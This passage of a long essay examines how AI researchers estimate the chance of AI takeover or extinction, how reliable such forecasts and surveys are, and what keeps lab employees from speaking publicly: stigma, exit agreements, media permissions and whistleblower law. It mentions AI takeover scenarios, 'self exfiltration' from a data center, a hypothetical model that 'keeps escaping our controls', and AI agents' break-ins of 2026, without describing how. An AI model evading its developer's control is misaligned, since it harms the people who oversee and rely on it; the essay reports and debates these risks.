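Christiano gives an 11% chance that an AI takeover kills most people, a 15% chance that AI built by humans takes over, and a 46% chance that we wreck our future. When a reader asked about the chance of takeover if nobody made any effort to prevent it, he said 50%, rising to 80–90% if that neglect continued indefinitely. None of these is the chance that literally everyone dies. A journalist could quote 11% to calm readers or 90% to frighten them without misquoting him, but it would be misleading to present any of these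 figures as "Christiano's p(doom)".

Christiano didn't claim much precision either. He asked readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. The 46% looks exact because it is a sum of smaller guesses. Only the 15% estimate had much to do with his job, and he advised against deferring even to that.

### The case against giving a number

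Gold, who builds infrastructure for AI, thinks a percentage misleads listeners about the speaker's expertise. Most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at Anthropic will assume it is an expert estimate. But no field has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Epidemiologists who argued about COVID could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology. Gold adds that Hubinger finished college in 2019 and that both he and Jacob Coxon have worked for less than a decade.

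The point about age is weak, because Geoffrey Hinton has worked on neural networks for about half a century and has no record of predicting extinctions either. Gold's stronger point is that a number also implies evidence. He accepts that putting numbers on beliefs can help technical people compare them and revise them as they learn more, but he objects that the public can't tell such a number from a measurement. Bryan Cantrill had been asking about this for years. In his 2023 talk *Intelligence is not Enough*, he quoted someone who saw a 5% chance of annihilation, and asked where these numbers come from.

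A fuller answer to Cantrill's question is in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways:

- Past cases: insurers do this with drivers, but extinction by AI resembles nothing that has happened before.
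- A reliable model: astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, but nobody has an equivalent theory of how technology and governments will develop.
- Personal judgement: the forecaster asks for trust on the strength of a good track record.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show who is good at forecasting very rare events. Suppose an exact forecaster knows the true probability of everything, and a nervous forecaster knows it too but never gives an answer below 1%. The nervous forecaster overstates a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. If the two forecast different events and we grade them by their squared errors, each would need to make around a trillion forecasts before the exact one had a 95% chance of scoring better. If both forecast the same events, something like a hundred thousand forecasts each would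 be enough, but nobody has a record that long.

They also suspect the estimates are too high. People go into AI research partly because they believe AI can change the world, and in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. This is plausible, but so is the opposite bias, since people who build AI for a living have a reason to think it safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using such forecasts, but not to academics making them or companies using them. They argue that a state that restricts what people can do owes them a reason they can examine, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% isn't such a reason.

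### What happens without numbers

Gold would like researchers to explain how things could go wrong and leave out the percentage. Listeners then have to supply their own. When Christiano spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of losing control, people who remembered his list might have thought of about 20%. Others could reasonably have taken it to mean 1% or 60%.

Cautious wording has misled people before. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that journalists had read a 2019 draft by Christiano and concluded that he thought a sudden or violent takeover fairly unlikely. The commenter also cited a 2017 summary by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which put the risk of a severe catastrophe at 1% to 10%. The commenter worried that readers fix on the bottom of such a range. So giving a number doesn't prevent misunderstanding, especially if the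 writer has rounded it down to sound reasonable.

Numbers are better than words at showing people where they disagree. A reader of Christiano's list thought the chance of disaster was at least 95% if society failed to respond effectively. Christiano's most comparable figure was 50%, for a takeover if nobody tried to prevent it. He thought the gap reflected a real disagreement, because nobody had persuaded him that takeover was the strong default. The reader then explained that the 95% covered cases where people tried policies that were too weak, so part of the gap arose because the two estimates assumed different conditions. If both had just said "very dangerous without regulation", they would probably have thought they agreed.

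Katja Grace, who leads a survey discussed below, replies differently in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argues that any decision about AI, including doing nothing, is a bet on the future, so refusing to state a probability only hides the guess. This is true, but it is a better reason for a government to ask for guesses than for a researcher to post one to millions of strangers.

An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, uses the uncertainty to argue for regulation. It recommends *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin doesn't need exact probabilities, but it needs some way to decide which disasters to take seriously, or we would also have to prepare for an alien invasion. The article's reason for taking AI seriously is that most experts see a substantial risk, so its argument still depends on their judgement.

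A researcher who wants to give a number can meet some of Gold's objections by saying what kind of number it is:

> This is only a guess, but I think there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone by 2040 if companies carry on as they are. People who know as much as I do give estimates from under 1% to over 50%.

This is still short enough to post, but Narayanan and Kapoor would object that even an honestly labeled guess shouldn't influence policy.

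### How good the forecasters are

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Nobody can test calibration on extinction, so the available evidence comes from easier questions.

Much of the evidence on how likely people think catastrophe is comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. The others were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records of predicting events such as elections and wars. They spent months trying to change each other's minds, mostly without success. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

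The organisers could later score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of happening by then and domain experts 8.6%.

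The superforecasters' underestimates of AI progress are some reason to suspect that their 0.38% is also too low, but not a strong one. Faster progress leaves less time to prevent a disaster, but it doesn't show that a disaster is coming. Both groups had expected too much progress on green technology, and they were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

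The correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks was close to zero, so accuracy on those questions doesn't give us a reason to favor one view of extinction. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot on the short-term questions, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this won't help with extinction if most forecasters share the same bias. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030.

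### Asking researchers for a probability

Researchers who post a p(doom) may be unusual, since most never do. The best-known attempt to find out what the rest think is the AI Impacts survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). In October 2023 the team wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%.

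Each respondent answered one of three questions, assigned at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Everyone also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of *high-level machine intelligence*, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| What the question asked about | Median answer | Share who said at least 10% |
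|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing extinction or similar, no deadline | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 38% |

Losing control of AI is only one way it could cause extinction, so extinction from losing control can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet the respondents who read about losing control gave higher answers. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have made extinction feel more likely.

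Wording mattered far more in the survey's questions about dates. Respondents collectively gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better than people by 2047, but by 2116 for every *occupation*. Grace and her co-authors don't treat their respondents as reliable forecasters, and they cite a study in which members of the public gave nearly a million times lower estimates of existential risk from AI after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning.

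Scientific American collected objections to the survey, including those of Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The question about "extremely bad" outcomes includes that assumption, but the three extinction questions don't, and their medians were as high or higher. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, which is harder to dispute.

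Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out conferences on AI ethics and suspected that it attracted junior people with less email to answer. But seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes, so an excess of junior respondents would hardly have moved the median.

Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that has campaigned on existential risk from AI. Grace told Scientific American that at least one survey should cover whether researchers take the risk seriously, and that she had written up the arguments against expecting extinction. In the FAQ she adds that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit on reaching the questions about extinction.

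Her best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The headline result therefore can't be due to committed worriers signing up in large numbers. But it also means many of the 5% answers came from people with no considered view. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although AI changed enormously in between, so the figure may partly be what people say when they think something is unlikely but don't want to rule it out.

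Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the survey's 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote about other disasters, and she thinks the share for extinction may be low. Headlines that gave a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated the survey's result.

### Asking researchers what worries them most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, deliberately avoided asking for probabilities. They think doing so treats researchers as if they had special access to the future, and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. In June and July 2024 they surveyed researchers who had written AI papers on arXiv, and analysed 4,260 responses. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

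Only 3.4% of the answers fell under existential risk. Malicious use was the most common category at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. The researchers sorted the answers by hand and had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%), so an answer about losing control of AI might not have counted towards the 3.4%. Together, the five categories cover at most 12% of the answers, since one answer could belong to several. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also says that the 3% figure is incomplete.

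O'Donovan's survey had a lower response rate than Grace's, though the gap is smaller than she suggests. She compares her 15% with O'Donovan's 4%, but her figure includes everyone who answered any question, while the 4% includes only the responses O'Donovan's team kept for analysis. Of the 99,516 people the team invited, 7.6% started the survey and 5.3% finished it, compared with about 14% of Grace's sample who finished hers.

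The two surveys measured different things, so the 3% does not rebut the 5%, though many people have read it that way. The 3% is a share of people, and the 5% is a typical person's probability. Suppose a researcher thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and is already spreading misinformation online. She may well name misinformation as her greatest worry, because it is happening now and she can do something about it. If every researcher answered as she did, Grace would find a median of 5% and O'Donovan would find that nobody named existential risk. Another researcher might put extinction at only 1% and still name it as his greatest worry because so much is at stake.

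The two surveys got broadly similar answers to similar questions. Grace's team also asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, and 86% of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, more than for any other scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came well down the list. So most researchers are more worried about other things, but many still see a real chance of something as bad as extinction. Karanam's headline overstates the case by claiming the survey suggests researchers aren't concerned about the existential threat.

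### How typical the outspoken researchers are

Hubinger's estimate looks high but not eccentric next to these results. In 2023, 41% of those asked gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similar within a century. He gave more than 10% for extinction alone within a decade, and presumably far fewer of them would have given such a high estimate. Both surveys predate the AI agents' break-ins of 2026, so views may have changed since.

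Samuel Marks has said that concern rises with seniority, but seniority made little difference in the 2023 survey by Grace's team. Both could be right, because Marks was describing AI developers and the survey covered published researchers across the whole field.

The survey also makes it hard to claim that the profession is on one side. About 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research.

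## What keeps researchers from speaking

Researchers risk almost nothing by ticking a box in a survey, but they can lose the respect of colleagues, influence at work, money or a job if they give the same answer in public. These risks are hard to measure because people who keep quiet leave little trace. Most of the evidence comes from researchers who eventually spoke, and their experience may not be typical.

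### Stigma in machine learning

In 2022 Rob Bensinger, who had worked at MIRI, tried to explain on LessWrong why machine-learning researchers so rarely talked about AGI. He thought they were mainly afraid of sounding like weird outsiders, and that their peers might take talk of danger as an attack on the field. Scientists also have little practice at holding back research because of its long-term effects, so anyone who suggests doing so tends to feel nervous and alone. Bensinger didn't think salaries explained much, since many of these researchers could get other good jobs.

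Bensinger also thought researchers have a reason to play AI up, because that makes their work sound important, and a reason to play it down, because that makes them sound serious. He thought many of them dealt with this conflict by being vague. Some argue about whether "AGI" is the right term. Others promise that AI will cure cancer but never say how, or agree that it will transform the world someday but call it irresponsible to speculate about when.

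Researchers can face social penalties for raising AGI safety even where nobody forbids it. One commenter had started out in the AI lab of a large technology company, where mentioning the subject was a faux pas, even over lunch. It was distracting, and it was rude because it implied that work everybody cared about might be harmful. It also lowered the speaker's status by suggesting that they might be "one of those LessWrong people". The commenter doubted that better arguments would help much, because most engineers take their moral concerns from the people around them. Another commenter said talk of AGI had become disreputable, rather like talk of nuclear fusion, because of the *AI winters*, periods when funding and interest collapsed after researchers had promised too much.

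Other commenters thought the arguments themselves were the problem. One didn't find them very strong and suspected they seemed convincing in effective altruist circles mostly because people who already believed them were more eager to discuss them. Another had read most of the introductions Bensinger recommended and found many of them old, long or full of gaps. If these commenters were right, many researchers kept quiet because nobody had persuaded them, as Goertzel had complained 12 years earlier. Bensinger's evidence was anecdotal and can't distinguish between the two explanations.

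Yoshua Bengio's account of his silence doesn't quite fit either of them. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he writes that he spent years minimising colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time. He calls this "motivated reasoning", and it ended when ChatGPT came out. A law against retaliation wouldn't have helped him speak up, because he wasn't hiding a belief.

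The stigma has weakened a lot since 2022, at least inside the frontier labs, whose chief executives signed the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) writes that many of his former colleagues are "terrified" by the systems they are building, and that such views are not fringe inside the companies. But he knew safety researchers at one unusually worried company, so his account is weak evidence about universities or the rest of the industry. Fortune (2024) listed Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among the research leaders who consider the threat to humanity overhyped. A student who hopes to work with one of them may still hesitate to voice such fears.

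### Exit agreements

Departing OpenAI staff could lose much of their pay if they didn't promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI paid staff partly in *profit participation units*, which carry a right to a share of the company's future profits, and many people earned more from these units than from their salaries. The paperwork they signed on joining required them to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. If they didn't, OpenAI could cancel their units, including vested ones. The release contained the promise not to criticise the company, called a *non-disparagement clause*, and barred signers from revealing that the clause existed.

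Keeping the clause secret did extra damage. People normally assume that a former employee who says nothing about a company has no complaints. If outsiders don't know about the clause, they will misread the silence it causes.

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024, and estimated this would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. The terms became public that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision allowing it should never have existed. OpenAI then told former staff that it wouldn't cancel their vested units, and released most of them from the non-disparagement clause. But people could sell their units only in sales that OpenAI organised, and some forum readers feared the company might exclude critics. One of them thought this very unlikely, but said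 the ambiguity alone would keep former staff a little afraid.

Attention soon turned to Anthropic, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish answered on LessWrong in the summer of 2024.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to promise not to criticise | Departing staff who wanted to keep their units | People who accepted severance agreements, and some staff outside the US |
| What refusing could cost | All vested units | Probably the severance pay |
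| Secrecy | Staff couldn't mention the clause | At least some staff couldn't mention it |
| Changes in 2024 | Gave up the threat to vested units and released most former staff | Began removing the clause in June and promised not to enforce it against safety concerns |

McCandlish wrote that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could say they had signed one. Oliver Habryka, who had raised the issue, replied that the agreements he knew of plainly forbade it. A former employee confirmed that theirs was "very explicit", but acknowledged that McCandlish might not have known. Anthropic later released that person from the whole agreement.

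Anthropic's defenders had a reasonable case. A startup founder had received template severance letters from an investor and a law firm, and both contained the same clauses. Turning down a few weeks' pay to keep the right to complain is also very different from giving up most of one's savings. But ordinary companies don't tell the public that their product could kill everyone, and McCandlish himself conceded that the routine use of these clauses conflicted with Anthropic's mission.

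He also mentioned an anonymous line for reporting breaches of the company's safety policy. Reports went to McCandlish himself, as the officer in charge of that policy. An employee who didn't trust him could go to the board, where the contact was Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister. One reader asked what someone with a concern about the chief executive should do, and an employee promised to suggest adding another board member. No reporting line can protect the only person who could have known about a problem.

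### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent body
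- to let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request was the most controversial because almost any company would resist letting employees decide when to publish its secrets. The signatories argued that they needed it because ordinary whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried them was legal.

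The list of signatories was itself evidence of employees' reluctance to speak openly. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, two weeks after the company had apologised for its exit agreements. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company who signed by name.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. By his account, he had received a formal warning for sending board members a memo about weak security, and lost his job after sharing a planning document with outside researchers for feedback. OpenAI denied that it fired him for raising security concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, his firing would probably have made a colleague hesitate to write a similar memo.

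### Media permission and influence inside a lab

Nanda was also the DeepMind employee who advised audiences to assume that people from large companies are holding something back. He gave that advice in a 2025 LessWrong discussion, after Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau had urged lab employees who would prefer a ban on AGI to say so in public.

He wouldn't publicly call for a ban, partly because he disagreed with the idea. He thought a ban had almost no chance politically and would probably work badly, and he didn't believe alignment was so hard that all other plans were doomed. But even if he had agreed, he expected that a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy people whose help he needed.

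Nanda then said that a large company lets staff talk to journalists or go on podcasts if it trusts them not to cause a headline such as "safety researcher at company A said B!!!". They can hold alarming views as long as they are careful about how they express them in public. Jargon helps, since "self exfiltration" makes a less catchy headline than "escape the data center". Anyone who causes a mess stops getting permission. He thought the company might fire an employee who repeatedly went on prominent podcasts, against instructions, to say inflammatory things, but more for the disobedience than for the belief.

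He worried less about being fired, which would risk "creating a martyr", than about losing influence. If safety researchers kept causing publicity problems, senior managers might come to see all of them as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening when it mattered. He was sure this had already happened to some extent, after several waves of departures from OpenAI. One person's bluntness would therefore also reduce the influence of colleagues who had said nothing.

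Nate Soares, who had been urging researchers to be blunt, replied that this caution misleads the public. Policymakers look to the labs to find out whether the danger is real, and cheerful technical interviews give the impression that scientists have it under control. He saw a huge difference between a lab employee who says there is a lot of risk and one who says "please shut everyone down including me", and elected officials had noticed that they never heard the second. He thought a researcher could mention in passing, in a friendly tone, that the situation was crazy and that stopping would be better, then continue the interview rather than rant for two hours.

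They also disagreed about what it would mean if a company withdrew permission over such a remark. Soares thought it would show that the company was using its alignment researchers to make a reckless project look responsible. Nanda thought it would show very little, because press officers are employed to avoid bad publicity, not to weigh the risk of extinction, and they are not the engineers and executives he hoped to influence. Soares accepted that a first warning might be bureaucratic habit, and suggested that the researcher use it to explain why extinction was different from other awkward subjects and see whether senior managers agreed.

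Another participant had once shared Nanda's view and now sided with Soares. While working at OpenAI, this person felt a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking in public, but often couldn't name anything worth fearing. At one point they hardly cared whether they stayed at the company, yet were still scared of doing something that might get them fired. They suggested looking for statements so reasonable that a company would disgrace itself by firing someone over them. Although this is one person's memory, it is good evidence that a chilling effect can arise without a rule or a threat.

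Conditions also varied between labs. An Anthropic employee who favoured a global moratorium wrote in the same discussion that they regularly said so at work and faced few consequences, but didn't expect this to be true elsewhere. A year before Evan Hubinger's post reached tens of millions of people, Soares pointed out that Hubinger could apparently voice such fears and keep his job at Anthropic.

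Nanda predicted that he would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees publicly asked for everyone to stop. In July 2026 more than a thousand signed a letter asking for ways to slow AI development. That is a milder request, so it doesn't strictly contradict his prediction, but it suggests that many more people will speak if they can do it together. His main claim, that publicity reduces researchers' influence, is much harder to check because outsiders can't see who persuades whom inside a company.

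Soares's complaint that audiences are misled is stronger. Nanda admitted that people who took his recent podcast as his full opinion might draw wrong conclusions, but he thought the risk was worth taking. A researcher in his position could reduce that risk by telling listeners at the start that the employer had approved the interview and might have edited it, and a company would find it hard to justify objecting to that disclosure.

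### Governments and investors

Companies that speak about the risks can also expect trouble from outside. In the prospectus for its share sale, published on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It said it might face investigations or selective enforcement, and that officials might treat it worse in government contracts or in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic also wrote that it expected to keep speaking about policy.

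*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the company's S-1 filing warns of existential risks from AI. The filing also warns that talking about these risks might hurt the share price.

The warning about backlash is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because, like the one about extinction, it helps protect the company against lawsuits. Anthropic's biggest fight with the government, over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, also had little to do with extinction. It began when the company sought assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Still, the fear of punishment for speech has some basis. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August that a parallel label was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic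 had said, although an appeals court upheld the main one in September.

It is hard to tell how much of this pressure reaches individual researchers, but it does so most directly through visas. Many foreign researchers need an employer's sponsorship to stay in the United States, so they have more to lose from a hostile government and can't resign as easily as their American colleagues.

Disclosures to investors can also create pressure on researchers to stay quiet. The State of AI, a news site, points out that playing down extinction in its prospectus would have been awkward for Anthropic, because Hubinger would have been contradicting it under his own name. Anthropic could avoid the contradiction by admitting the risk, which it did, or by getting its researchers to say less. There is no public sign that it tried to silence Hubinger. Companies with less outspoken staff may find it easier to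 prevent such statements.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowers at AI companies only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to address the problem. Companies may not punish them for reporting or make them sign away the right to do so, and the largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

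The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law's own transparency rules, for example by not following its published safety framework, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that an AI model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the model helping with weapons of mass destruction or evading its developer's control.

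Human extinction obviously passes the threshold of 50 people, but a general opinion about extinction probably isn't a protected disclosure.

| What a safety employee says | To the attorney general | On social media |
|---|---|---|
| "We released this model without a test that our published framework requires." | Probably protected | SB 53 doesn't apply |
| "This model keeps escaping our controls, and we're about to deploy it anyway." | Probably protected | SB 53 doesn't apply |
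| "I think there's a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade." | Probably not protected | SB 53 doesn't apply |

The 10% estimate is about the whole industry's future and doesn't identify anything specific that one company is doing. A court might be more generous to an employee who tied the estimate to a particular project and explained the connection. Coxon probably wouldn't have qualified at all, because he worked on pretraining and posted his warning on X.

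A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would cover employees and contractors, whatever their role, and would stop companies from using contracts to take the protection away. It would protect people who report a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI, even if the company has broken no law, which would meet one of the main complaints in the "Right to Warn" letter. But the danger would still have to be specific, and the bill is about reports to officials, Congress or the employer. It wouldn't create a general right to speak publicly, such as on a podcast.

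Some older laws written for other purposes may help. California forbids employers from controlling their workers' political activities, which might cover an employee who campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Federal law protects staff of listed companies who report that investors are being misled, so a researcher who thought a prospectus left out a serious danger could have a case. All these laws mostly help people who have already lost a job and can afford to sue. They don't stop senior managers from quietly leaving a colleague out of meetings.

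### The fear of thinking aloud

Forums also discourage people from speaking. The commenter who described the awkward lunches in 2022 had an idea for reaching engineers but wouldn't share it, even in a discussion of why scientists were afraid to voice unpopular opinions. The idea was unpopular on LessWrong, and the commenter didn't yet have "enough social capital" there to risk it.

The fear of strangers can have a similar effect. People use forums to try out half-formed ideas, and some argue that they shouldn't change how they talk among themselves to suit hostile critics. But anyone can read LessWrong or take a screenshot of it. Researchers learn from experiences like Sam Bowman's deleted post to move such conversations into private chat groups. That protects them from misquotation, but strangers can then no longer point out mistakes, as readers did with Goertzel's premises and Kruel's questions.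 No one knows how often this happens, since private conversations leave no public record.

Sceptics inside safety circles have their own reasons to keep quiet. Bagiński and Buteau wanted their community to praise lab employees who speak out and to be "deeply skeptical of the motives" of those who don't. One commenter called this "a threat by proxy". Buteau answered that it was more like the dirty looks people get for taking all the pizza at a conference, but dirty looks also change how people behave. Another reader predicted that such a norm would pressure people to sound more extreme than they were. Nanda asked readers to remember that someone who stays silent may simply disagree.

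The discussion gives mixed evidence. Nanda's main comment attracted so many disagreement votes that a reader who shared his view was puzzled. But when an OpenAI employee wrote there that the chance of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades was "tiny", and that he felt good about speeding up the work, most of the replies were polite questions about his reasons. A sceptic with a secure job at OpenAI probably risks little by being frank on LessWrong. It may be harder for a young researcher whose funders, flatmates and potential employers all expect the worst.

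### Leaving or staying

A worried researcher who finds it hard to speak freely inside a company can leave. Bengio called for this on 8 October 2026 in an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicts with the goal of getting the next model out. He also wrote that LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI, needed people. It had just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. His recruiting gave him an interest in researchers leaving, though that doesn't make his argument wrong.

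Others had made the case before him. *It's time for safety conscious researchers to leave Anthropic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, relies less on the risk of AI escaping control. Its author also worried about conflict between states and about a few people gaining enormous power, which could happen even if the company's alignment work succeeded.

The case for staying at a lab depends on having influence there, which can fade. Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that people at OpenAI who focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized". Bagiński and Buteau suggest a test for people about to join a lab: would they be surprised if, a few years later, they were getting along with everybody and pushing for much less than they had planned? If not, their reason for joining is weak. This is a good test, and it would work better if people wrote down in advance what would make them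 leave.

Resigning has less effect if the public can't tell who has left. Soares thought policymakers would take notice if every alignment researcher resigned in protest. Nanda doubted it, because much of the ordinary work of making a model follow instructions can pass for alignment research, and most people who do that work would stay. A company could lose everyone who worries about extinction and still appear to have a large safety team.

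Benton found a middle way by leaving Anthropic to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI companies' systems. He thinks a company could lose control of its AI without the public finding out, and he wants outside checks to make this less likely. A few others can do the same, but evaluators need companies or governments to give them access, and they need friends among the staff who remain.

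Resigning isn't obviously better for someone who mainly wants to be heard. Coxon got an enormous audience by leaving, but Hubinger's reply was so striking because he still worked there and had something to lose. A resignation is also news only once, and what a former employee knows about a lab goes out of date within months. Former employees must still protect trade secrets, so they can say how frightened they are but often can't publish the evidence. Critics then complain, as they did about Coxon, that the warning contains nothing new.

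## The case for speaking plainly and the case for restraint

A researcher who leaves a lab is no longer bound by the employer's limits on speech but still has to decide what to say. Some people think hiding a fear of extinction is dishonest and doesn't work. Others think even a sincere warning can do harm.

### Soares's argument for courage

Nate Soares's 2025 essay for MIRI is mostly about what works. By "courage" he means naming what you think is the real problem in plain language. He says this is compatible with being polite, and with telling a senator that he doesn't have to agree. His argument rests on four premises:

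- Manner: listeners treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it.
- Substitution: people who fear superintelligence often talk about something milder, such as terrorists using AI to make bioweapons, because they expect it to go over better.
- Suspicion: a mild proposal looks odd coming from someone with an extreme belief, and listeners notice.
- Discomfort: speakers mistake their own unease about saying something unusual for evidence that it would go badly.

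If these are all true, a speaker who softens the message loses credibility and gets little in return.

Soares's strongest example is a dinner with an elected official. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. The guests had softened their message for someone who was more frightened than they sounded. This was a single dinner with an unnamed politician, and one commenter objected that the story shows which beliefs go over well but offers little evidence about how to express them.

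A commenter who had spent about a year at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, offered some independent support. The commenter had expected that recruiting people over other issues first and persuading them about extinction later would be easier. PauseAI got the organisers of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share its material, but nobody took it up. Its media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The commenter now thinks extinction should be at the front of everything PauseAI does. Artists who were angry about copyright may simply have wanted a copyright campaign, but recruiting them through that issue was clearly harder than the commenter had expected.

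The premise about suspicion is weaker. People often ask for less than they want, and listeners rarely find this sinister. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can campaign for $15 because $15 is more likely to pass. A mild proposal becomes suspicious when the speaker hides the larger aim, and the speaker can avoid this by stating the aim along with the proposal.

### What the book endorsements show

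Soares's main evidence is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He is fairly open about how he selected the praise.

| Whom they asked | Response |
|---|---|
| Celebrities they had no connection with | Few replied |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined; some praised it privately |
| National security professionals | Of about seven, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time |
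| Well-known people they could reach through acquaintances | Most gave a solid endorsement |

The result for national security professionals is impressive, since they had no obvious reason to flatter the authors. But seven people is a tiny sample, and Soares and Yudkowsky chose whom to ask. Soares also admits that their table of attempts "quickly devolved into chaos" and that he has probably forgotten some failures.

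The two groups whose support would matter most, people who build AI and people who write laws, mostly declined to endorse the book. Soares would attribute this to fear, which is plausible given the stigma and pressure inside companies, but many of them may also have thought the book was wrong. Even an endorsement is a small commitment, since someone can call a book important without agreeing to ban anything.

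Courage may not explain all of the change. One commenter thought the range of acceptable opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had been receptive since the summer of 2023, and that blunt people had spent years preparing the ground. Both were happening at once, so the endorsements can't show how much each contributed.

### The fight over SB 1047

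Soares also drew on the failure of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. While friends were helping to draft it, he had advised them to be much more explicit about extinction and to ask for rules strong enough to prevent it. One of them took the veto as proof that his advice was "dead wrong", reasoning that the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder one might have survived. Soares concluded that the bill had been too timid for anyone to see what it was for.

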